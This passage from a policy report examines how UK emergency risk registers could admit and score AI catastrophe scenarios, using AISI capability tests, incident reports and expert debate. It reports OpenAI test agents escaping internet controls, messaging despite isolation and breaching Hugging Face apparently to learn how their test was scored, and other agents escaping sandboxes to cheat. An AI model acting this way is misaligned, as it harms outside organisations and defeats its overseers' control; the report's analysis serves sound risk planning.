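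Research on decisions under uncertainty supports the planning test. A chapter on risk analysis from the US National Academies cites a 2013 report that recommends scenarios for events whose likelihood or impact is almost unknown. On that view, the lack of a probability is a reason to write an AI scenario. But the test can be abused. A government with no power to make a foreign company shut down its computers might decide that planning for a shutdown abroad is pointless, even though an exercise should reveal that it lacks this power.

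### What capability tests establish

Tests of AI systems are most useful for the causal question. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months by its November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

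Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it could compare models over time. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

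The 4.7-month estimate is less precise than it looks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. There are also only six long tasks, and the longest takes just 12 hours. But the direction of the trend does not depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar estimate of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software work.

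AISI also runs longer simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a second network, where every earlier model had failed, in three of ten attempts.

If the 32 steps of the attack were independent and equally hard, a model that finished three times in ten would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and a model that finished six times in ten would succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points at each step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. This may be why a capability can seem to appear suddenly, although with ten attempts per model, luck could account for much of the difference between these two models.

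These results make it plausible that an AI system could carry out most of an attack on a company by itself. They do not show whether it could do so against defenders who were responding, because AISI's test networks had no active defences and the models started with access to them. AISI also told the models to attack, whereas an agent given a different task might never try. The simulated networks had no patients or customers to harm.

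### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had got past controls designed to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how an automated program would score their test.

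The harm was small. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. OpenAI found that agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset, but it reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

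METR's figures are uncertain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident. However, both companies agree that the breach happened and that OpenAI's models carried it out, and these main facts do not depend on the exact number of agents.

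OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". For emergency planners, the time OpenAI took to discover the wider problem is more worrying than the harm. Agents first got unintended access to the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's security team closed off one route in early July and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. OpenAI discovered the wider problem after a security alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first access. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it.

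Other developers have had similar failures. ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's agents escaped their restricted test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents vary widely in seriousness, and not all were break-ins, but they make it hard to treat the July breach as peculiar to one company or model.

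Ministers have also begun to reason from events abroad. ITPro reported that Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in October that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major cyber attack similar to a recent healthcare breach in Australia. That breach is better evidence that health services are vulnerable than that AI agents will escape control, which is a separate claim.

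Together, the tests and the incidents support a scenario of limited harm. AISI's tests did not establish whether AI could succeed against a real organisation or whether agents would attack without instructions, but the July breach showed that both can happen. A planner now has evidence for each part of a scenario in which agents break into several organisations, take data and credentials, and go unnoticed by their operator for weeks.

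Agents that ordinary customers use may be less likely to behave this way. OpenAI was running these agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. But it made no difference to the people affected that the model was unreleased.

### From a breach to a national catastrophe

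A national catastrophe would require much more than a larger version of the July breach:

| | What happened in July | What a catastrophe would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Technology companies | Systems that keep people alive or the economy running |
| Effect | Agents copied data and took credentials | Agents stop services or corrupt vital records |
| Duration | The attack lasted a few days | Disruption continues for weeks despite attempts to stop it |
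| Spread | A few organisations | Many essential organisations at the same time |
| Backup arrangements | Essential services did not need them | They fail as well |

Duration has the weakest evidence. The agents regained internet access after OpenAI's repairs, which is a mild form of the persistence planners worry about. But METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI later began stopping the remaining tests. Agents that kept working after the companies running them tried to switch them off would be a much bigger problem.

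Analysts can connect frequent small incidents to rare large ones by asking how many more things must go wrong. Suppose that, after an incident as serious as the July breach, each of the five conditions in the right-hand column has a 1 in 4 chance of being met, given that those above it have been met. The chance that the incident becomes a catastrophe is then 1 in 4⁵, or about 0.1%. If ten such incidents happened within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 1%. If each condition had a 1 in 3 chance instead, that five-year chance would be about 4%, one likelihood band higher. These figures are invented, and no expert could confidently say whether 1 in 4 or 1 in 3 was closer to the truth.

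A series of incidents that stopped short of catastrophe cannot supply the missing number either. Suppose there had been 50 serious incidents and none had become a catastrophe. If each had the same chance, q, of becoming one, the probability of seeing no catastrophes would be (1 − q)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 5.8%. The record would therefore be compatible with any chance from zero to almost 6% per incident. At the top of that range, ten more incidents would have a 45% chance of producing at least one catastrophe.

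The 2026 incidents make the early part of a catastrophe scenario much easier to defend, but they provide very little evidence about its end. A scenario that includes hospital closures or a long payment outage needs separate evidence, such as how those services coped with the global IT outage of 2024, and a reason to think that agents could cause the same failures and sustain them.

### Malicious for five days, then an accident

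The UK method requires officials to decide whether an event is malicious before they choose the number of years over which to assess its likelihood. The actions of an autonomous AI system may not fit either category. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

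A British official scoring the same kind of event would have used a two-year window on 16 July and a five-year window on 21 July, although nothing about the danger had changed. If the risk is constant, a five-year probability P₅ converts to a two-year probability as follows:

P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₅)^(2/5)

| Chance over five years | Likelihood band | Chance over two years | Likelihood band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
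| 10% | 5–25% | 4.1% | 1–5% |
| 15% | 5–25% | 6.3% | 5–25% |
| 20% | 5–25% | 8.5% | 5–25% |

The Australian panel's estimate of a 10–20% chance of loss of control over five years converts to about 4–9% over two years. The lower end of the estimate then falls into the next lower likelihood band, as does any five-year estimate between 5% and about 12%.

The window also distorts comparisons in the current register, which assesses malicious attacks over two years and accidents over five. A cyber attack with a 10% chance in two years has about a 23% chance in five, so it can appear in the same band as an accident that is less than half as likely over five years. Officials accept this because they think malicious threats change too quickly for a five-year estimate.

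That reason depends on the speed of change, so it applies to AI agents whether or not anyone wants them to cause harm. Two years is therefore the more defensible window. British officials also already make forecasts about AI over that period. IBTimes UK reports that in November the National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which means an 80–90% chance on the intelligence yardstick.

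The existing categories are not especially strict. In its 2025 register, the UK government listed a "malicious drone incident" among accidents and system failures, and it kept the entry after removing its risk matrix. Officials could also list an AI scenario without a matrix while they decided how to score it.

Choosing two years only partly solves the problem, because the conversion still assumes a constant risk. AISI's doubling times give reason to doubt that assumption. The length of task that AI can complete would grow eightfold in two years if it doubled every eight months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Over five years, it would grow about 180-fold or 7,000-fold, and these figures are too far apart for either to be much use as a planning assumption. AISI also warns that its trend is not a prediction.

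Changing risk can matter more than the choice of window. Each row in this table describes the same 20% chance over five years:

| Pattern of risk | Chance in the first two years | Chance in the last two years, if nothing has happened before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| Stays constant | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Halves every year | 15.9% | 2.1% |

If the risk doubles every year, officials using a two-year window would start with a score in the 1–5% band and end with one in the 5–25% band, even if they understood the danger perfectly from the start. The bottom row is also possible, because developers might respond to the 2026 incidents with much better controls, and the greatest danger could then come in the next year or two.

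AISI's growth rates measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, so they should not be used in this table as rates of harm. A system that can complete a task 34 times longer is not 34 times more likely to cause a disaster, and the disaster would not necessarily kill 34 times as many people. A short, simple error can cut off a city's water if an AI system controls the valves, whereas even a highly skilled 12-hour attack on a test network harms nobody. Skill beyond what is needed to defeat a target's defences also makes no difference. Growth in task length is better used as a warning that last year's estimate may be out of date.

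### Rules for letting a scenario in

Governments could turn the three tests of plausibility into explicit rules, or require a precedent. Each rule would produce a different register:

| Rule | AI scenarios it would admit | What it would exclude | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance exceeds 0.2% | Any that experts score above the line | Very rare disasters, including the nuclear accident now in the register | Nobody can check the experts' scores |
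| Something similar has happened somewhere | Breaches by AI agents, now that some have occurred | Every AI catastrophe | Planners have to wait for the first disaster |
| Tests or incidents have demonstrated each step | Limited breaches now; longer disruption if agents prove able to outlast attempts to stop them | Permanent loss of control | Steps that are possible separately may be very unlikely together |
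| A plan would reduce the harm | Disruption that people can eventually stop | Human extinction | Officials may exclude whatever they are unready for |

Requiring a precedent sets the strictest standard of evidence but offers the least protection. It would have kept a breach like July's out of the register until July, too late to prepare for that one. A 0.2% floor would admit almost any AI scenario that worries experts if officials used those experts' estimates, but would reject most of them if officials relied on forecasters with much lower estimates.

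The best starting point is to admit a scenario if its path to harm has been demonstrated and planning for it would be useful, and to assess its probability afterwards, when scoring it. A scenario in which AI agents disrupt several organisations for days would qualify, because good evidence supports the path up to the start of the disruption and the plan would include tasks that nobody is currently assigned. Officials could give its likelihood a wide uncertainty range. A ten-week shutdown of hospitals would be left out until its path was demonstrated, or included as a more extreme variation with its unproven steps marked. Human extinction would stay out of the emergency register.

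However, demanding proof of every step can be too strict. For example, nobody can safely test whether an AI system would keep hospitals offline for a month. For steps like that, officials might accept evidence from a similar failure with a different cause, as they accept evidence from blackouts in other countries.

### When to change it

A scenario included one year may be too mild the next. Officials can revise the classified assessment at any time, but the public version is still published only occasionally. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

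A fixed schedule is simple, and it forces officials to look again even if nothing dramatic has happened. It also leaves gaps. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that AI can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. Officials could fill the gaps by agreeing in advance which events would trigger a revision, and what each would change:

- If an AI system defeats a simulated network with active defences, officials reassess the likelihood of the cyber scenarios. AISI is already developing tests of this kind.
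- If agents breach an organisation outside the company running them, officials add or reconsider a scenario of limited harm. The July breach would have met this condition.
- If agents regain access after a repair, officials reconsider how long the disruption could last. This happened at OpenAI on 8 July.
- If agents interrupt an essential service, officials reconsider the impact score and which organisations the scenario affects.

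The last three would act on real events, so they are harder to dismiss than a test score, but they depend on someone reporting the events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not understand the significance. If the information did not reach the right people inside the company, it was unlikely to reach a government department. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. The UK is still considering how to have near misses reported.

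Triggers based on tests also need care. Some of the newest models have reached the limit of AISI's shorter tasks, so a rule that applied only once a system completed a 24-hour task might never take effect, because no such task was in the set. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. In the longer simulations, AISI used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times its usual limit, and found that a higher limit would probably have improved results further. A newer version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI had tested earlier, so officials who reviewed the scenario only when a company announced a new model could miss an important change. They would also miss unreleased models, including the one behind most of the July breach.

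If planners had no way to revise the scenario downwards, it could only become more severe as new results came in. Officials could let each AI assumption expire after a set period, perhaps 12 months, unless its owner produced fresh evidence for it. If AI agents repeatedly failed against defended networks, or companies showed that they could shut down every copy of an agent within an hour, planners could assume a shorter disruption or a lower likelihood.

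## How to score the severity of an AI catastrophe

Officials can agree that an AI scenario is plausible but disagree about how bad it would be. This is the second question that divides the approaches to AI risk. Officials who treat AI as a chronic risk don't need an impact score, and those who treat it as an amplifier use the score of whichever emergency it makes worse. But officials who use a separate AI scenario, or a model with many outcomes, need a scale that can distinguish ten days of disruption from the end of a society, and the UK's scale cannot do this.

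### A top category with no ceiling

The UK's top impact score, 5, has no upper limit, so the loss of the entire population of about 67 million would score the same as an accident that killed 1,100. The upper limits for deaths in the first four categories are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If officials continued this pattern, the top category would become seven categories, scored 5 to 11. The pandemic scenario, with roughly 840,000 deaths, would score 9, and the loss of the whole population would score 11.

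This causes trouble when planners compare a fairly likely disaster with an unlikely but much larger one. Suppose disaster A has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and disaster B has a 0.1% chance of killing 20 million. One way to compare them is by expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- Disaster A: 10% × 2,000 = 200 expected deaths
- Disaster B: 0.1% × 20 million = 20,000 expected deaths

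B is 100 times worse on this measure. But both score 5 for impact, so they differ on the grid only in likelihood, where A is three bands higher. A minister who looked only at the grid would rank A far above B.

The fault lies in the top impact category, because the rest of the grid is fairly consistent. The likelihood bands (0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%) also rise by a factor of five, so a scenario that is one band less likely and one category more deadly has about the same expected deaths. If the impact scale ran to 11, A would score 9 (4 for likelihood plus 5 for impact) and B would score 12 (1 plus 11). That three-point gap represents a factor of 125 in expected deaths, close to the true ratio of 100.

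Expected deaths are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the chance of B were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, its expected deaths would fall to 200, the same as A's. For an AI catastrophe, it is hard to show which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth.

### What national assessments leave out

*Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) examines how choices like these affect national risk assessments by ranking six invented risks under different assumptions. It varies the severity of the scenario, the period (one year or 50), the decision rule, and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future death counts than a present one. In a later summary, Boyd and Wilson report that the order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses. Three of the risks sat close together in the high-priority corner of a grid, although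 one had 20 times the expected deaths of another.

They also examined five countries' assessments and found that these included few, if any, risks that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. They consider this omission a critical error. They argue that a government need not value future generations to care about extinction, because several such risks appear to have more expected deaths than all the commonly listed risks, even over one year and counting only people alive today.

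Figures from research on biological threats can help test that claim. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* compares the benefits of spending $250 billion on different dangers. It assumes the money would cut the risk of disasters killing 10,000–100,000 people by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%. Reducing the risk of the smaller disasters would then cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life saved. Reducing the risk of extinction still looks extremely cheap, largely because the calculation includes 10¹⁶ years of future life.

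The result is less clear if we count only the 8 billion or so people now alive, with 50 years of life each. With the paper's highest estimates of extinction risk (0.05–2% a century), preventing extinction would cost about $3,000 to $125,000 per year of life, which is still much cheaper than preventing disasters. With its lowest estimates, the cost would be about $800,000 to $39 million, and most of that range is above the cost of preventing disasters. So Boyd and Wilson's argument can succeed without counting future generations, but only for people who accept the higher probabilities.

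Boyd and Wilson reply that governments already list risks with very uncertain probabilities. Switzerland put the annual chance of one severe solar storm scenario at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. That revision would move the storm down two likelihood bands on the UK's scale. The comparison helps their case for including uncertain risks, but scientists can study past solar storms, for example through traces in tree rings, and have no such record for AI.

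*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, cites Toby Ord's subjective estimate of about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century. Ord offered this figure as a guide to the order of magnitude. If the risk were constant, the chance over five years would be about 0.9%. An estimate a tenth as large would fall into the register's bottom band.

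### Could AI cause human extinction?

The amount of water limits a flood, and an epidemic usually slows as people become immune. People who consider extinction possible argue that a highly capable AI system with harmful goals would have no such natural limit, because it could respond to attempts to stop it.

Their case begins with some AI companies' aim to build systems that outperform people at almost every mental task, including planning and hacking. Nobody can reliably ensure that such systems have the goals their developers intended. Companies and governments also have strong incentives to give AI more access to important systems, because those that hold back may fall behind their rivals.

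Stix and colleagues call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause loss of control. Either harmful goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger it. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. If the chance of a trigger were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%. To keep the 50-year chance below 1%, the annual chance could be no more than about 0.02%.

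This argument supports the claim that a serious threat will eventually arise, but it does not show that it would end in extinction. Extinction would also require AI to gain control over critical systems, as the UK Government noted in 2023. The annual risk could fall as safeguards improve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

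Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little without access to money, machines or networks. People can restrict that access, monitor the system and install automatic cut-offs, even if they never fully understand its goals. On this view, a catastrophe would require many safeguards to fail over a long period in which people could notice and correct smaller failures. They still worry about AI increasing inequality, concentrating power and damaging public trust, but they regard an AI takeover as speculative.

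Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt AI faster than the comparison with older technologies suggests. They also argue that AI could speed up AI research, so a company might develop a far more capable system before the wider economy had changed much. Later that year, members of both camps agreed in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would no longer be a normal technology if it could do everything people can. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen.

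The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar division. Some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, some think it could well happen, and others think it is unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing one, though they were improving in relevant areas. It appeared in February, before the breach of Hugging Face in July.

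That breach provides some evidence for each side. The harm was small and the attack soon wound down, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But the agents were part of an internal test, and they used access that nobody had given them. When hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, fewer services depend on it, but slow adoption offers less protection against an AI system that breaks in.

Officials can use this disagreement when they set an impact score. If they accept the argument about slow adoption, they can estimate the worst harm within two years by listing the services that depend on AI and asking how long each could run without it. If they also take unauthorised access seriously, they have to include services that don't use AI, which will usually raise the score. In either case, they can set a score without deciding whether extinction is possible.

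### Does an emergency register need outcomes nobody could respond to?

Emergency planners can object that extinction has no place in their register, whatever its probability. The UK government's register includes the capabilities needed to respond to and recover from each emergency, but a capability such as a stockpile of medicines is useless if nobody survives. An extinction entry could also distort spending, because even a tiny probability multiplied by 67 million deaths can exceed the expected deaths from regular floods and heatwaves.

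Under an old version of the government's entry rules, in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally wanted evidence that a risk other than a deliberate attack had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An event with exactly that chance of killing the whole UK population would account for 670 expected deaths a year. Extinction could therefore pass both the likelihood rule and any test of severity, so the planners' objection has to rest on the purpose of the register.

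One reply is that the register also guides prevention. The UK government says the changes in its 2026 edition partly reflect its efforts to "prevent and deter threats". Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* makes this link more explicit, describing how officials assess the capabilities needed to prevent hazards as well as those that reduce their impact.

An entry for a severe AI catastrophe could give a department a reason to fund specific preventive measures. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task and checking what else it could do with each tool it receives. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, suggest keeping people in charge of critical systems, with "kill switches", and building infrastructure in separate modules so that it does not all fail at once.

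Governments can fund prevention without an emergency score, as the UK did for climate change. Boyd and Wilson argue that officials can debate whether to prioritise a catastrophic risk only if the national assessment includes it. This is too strong as a general rule, but more convincing for a risk with no public entry elsewhere, such as loss of control in the UK.

Planners can also score an earlier stage, when a response is still possible. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 United Nations report on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when they combine with existing weaknesses. An AI system that has disrupted several companies but can still be shut down is an ordinary emergency, with people to contact, computers to isolate and services to restore. Whoever decides how many engineers to employ should care a great deal whether failure would mean another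 week of disruption or something permanent, even though the engineers' work is the same either way.

The planners' objection also applies to fewer outcomes than it seems to. A catastrophe that killed millions would leave millions of survivors needing water, food and power. Boyd and Wilson point out that the US law on catastrophic risks requires plans for meeting these needs. Extinction would leave nothing for an emergency service to do, so the strongest reason to score it is to decide how much to spend on preventing the stages before it.

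### Harms that are hard to count

Some AI harms would get low severity scores even on a scale with no upper limit. People could gradually let AI make more decisions in companies, courts and government until they could no longer change course, without anyone dying. UK officials score each dimension of impact, such as casualties, lost working hours and public outrage, from 0 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Outrage would stay low if people slowly got used to losing influence, and the economy might even grow.

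Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their three degrees of loss of control because it is so uncertain. Officials could still measure parts of it by asking how easily people could reverse the change. For example, they could test how well a benefits office could work for a month without its AI system, and count the staff who still knew how to decide a claim. A steady decline in either would fit better in the government's assessment of chronic risks than in a score for a single emergency.

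A simple average can understate damage to institutions. In 2026, the UK government described the overall impact score as driven by the "most severe consequences" across its seven dimensions, which helps avoid this problem. For example, if AI-made recordings discredited an election but hurt nobody, the scenario might score 5 on one dimension and 0 on the other six. The average would be only 0.7, while the highest score would be 5.

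Someone still has to define what a score of 5 means for public trust. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and human rights violations are difficult to estimate clearly, even on a scale that uses words instead of numbers. Officials could use a proxy for trust, such as voter turnout, but turnout can also rise because people are angry or afraid. A minister would probably find a written account of what citizens could no longer do, such as challenge an official decision, more useful than a number.

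Harm abroad is easier to count, but the UK's method gives it little weight because officials mainly consider domestic effects, even for events abroad. On the 2026 grid, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies scores 4 for impact, the same as low temperatures and snow. Nuclear use could kill far more people, but most of them would be outside the UK.

If every country scored only its own losses, a global AI disaster could look moderate everywhere. Suppose a failure killed 500 people in each of 40 countries. Using the UK's thresholds, every country would score it 4 for deaths, although 20,000 people had died in total. A shared assessment would count all 20,000 deaths, but countries disagree even about familiar hazards. CSS's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* finds that nine European countries' estimates of likelihood and impact differ notably for hazards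 such as pandemics and severe space weather, even though the countries face related risks.

A disaster abroad can also cause domestic harm that officials overlook. Boyd and Wilson describe how a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could damage New Zealand mainly by stopping trade, which would leave farmers short of fuel for their machinery. An AI failure that stopped foreign ports or payment systems could affect the UK similarly. Officials could count these losses on the existing scale if they traced the supply chain far enough.

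### Four ways to change the scale

Suppose an AI incident has begun and has a 90% chance of killing 100 people, a 9% chance of killing 5,000, and a 1% chance of killing 1 million. The table shows four ways to record its severity, using steps of five for any scores above 5.

| Remedy | How officials would record the incident | Main cost to a planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra top categories | 9, if they use the worst outcome | Experts have to choose between levels of harm that nobody has observed |
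| A separate catastrophic register | The 1 million deaths go on a second list, and the smaller outcomes stay on the first | Two lists to maintain, and possibly no owner for the step between them |
| A range | 100 to 1 million deaths | No single case to prepare for |
| Scoring by stage | 3, 5 and 9, each with its own likelihood | More estimates, and a need to recognise each stage as it happens |

Adding categories would be the simplest change. Only six entries on the UK's 2026 grid have the top impact score, so officials would have little to rescore. Canadian officials already ask participants to judge severity by order of magnitude. But the added categories may still be too few. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method, which has a higher top level than most, in a workshop on nuclear war and found its upper categories "seriously inadequate". For AI, the main drawback is that officials would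 have to guess whether 1 million or 10 million people would die, and that guess would become an official score.

A separate register could use a longer period and different kinds of evidence. The US has a legal basis for something similar in a 2022 law. According to Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, the law defines an existential risk by its potential to cause human extinction and defines global catastrophic risk separately. Boyd and Wilson cite a European Commission recommendation that national assessments include any risk likely to cost more than 0.6% of national income, however rare. For an economy of £3 trillion, that would be £18 billion.

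A second register could become a place to put risks that nobody intends to act on. To prevent this, Boyd and Wilson propose an independent official, such as a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. In their own research, 56–63% of New Zealanders supported institutional reforms to manage global catastrophic risk. The official could keep reminding ministers of these risks, but emergency planners would still have to decide when an incident had escalated from a risk on the first register to one on the second.

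Ranges are the most honest way to show disagreement, but planners must still choose a point within them. Ziosi and colleagues mention two measures from finance that could help. Value at risk is a loss that will be exceeded only rarely, for example no more than 5% of the time. In the invented incident, it is 5,000 deaths. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is 204,000 deaths here. A hospital that prepared for the first figure would need far fewer beds than one that prepared for the second.

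Scoring by stage keeps the information planners need most. In the example, the incident has a 10% chance of passing the first stage and, if it does, a 10% chance of passing the second. Its expected deaths are 90 + 450 + 10,000 = 10,540, and about 95% of them come from the worst outcome. Halving the deaths in the two smaller outcomes would reduce expected deaths by 270, while halving the chance of moving from the second stage to the third would reduce them by almost 5,000. The best investment might therefore be a faster way to shut down AI agents, even if extra hospital beds would be useful more often.

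That conclusion depends on the chance of moving from the second stage to the third. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10, the worst outcome would add only ten expected deaths, and most of the benefit would come from reducing the 5,000. Planners would also need visible boundaries between the stages, such as agents regaining access after a shutdown or a second essential service failing. An AI system that concealed its actions until it could no longer be stopped would pass through the early stages unseen, so stage scores are least useful for the scenario that most worries people who fear extinction.

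Even so, officials could start by scoring each stage and add higher categories only for the last stage. Emergency services could use the early scores to decide what to prepare for, and ministers could use the final score to judge how much depends on stopping the incident early. This would take more work than giving a single score of 5, and officials would have to publish a very uncertain estimate of the final step. They could limit the risk of false precision by showing how the ranking changes when that estimate is 10 or 100 times lower.
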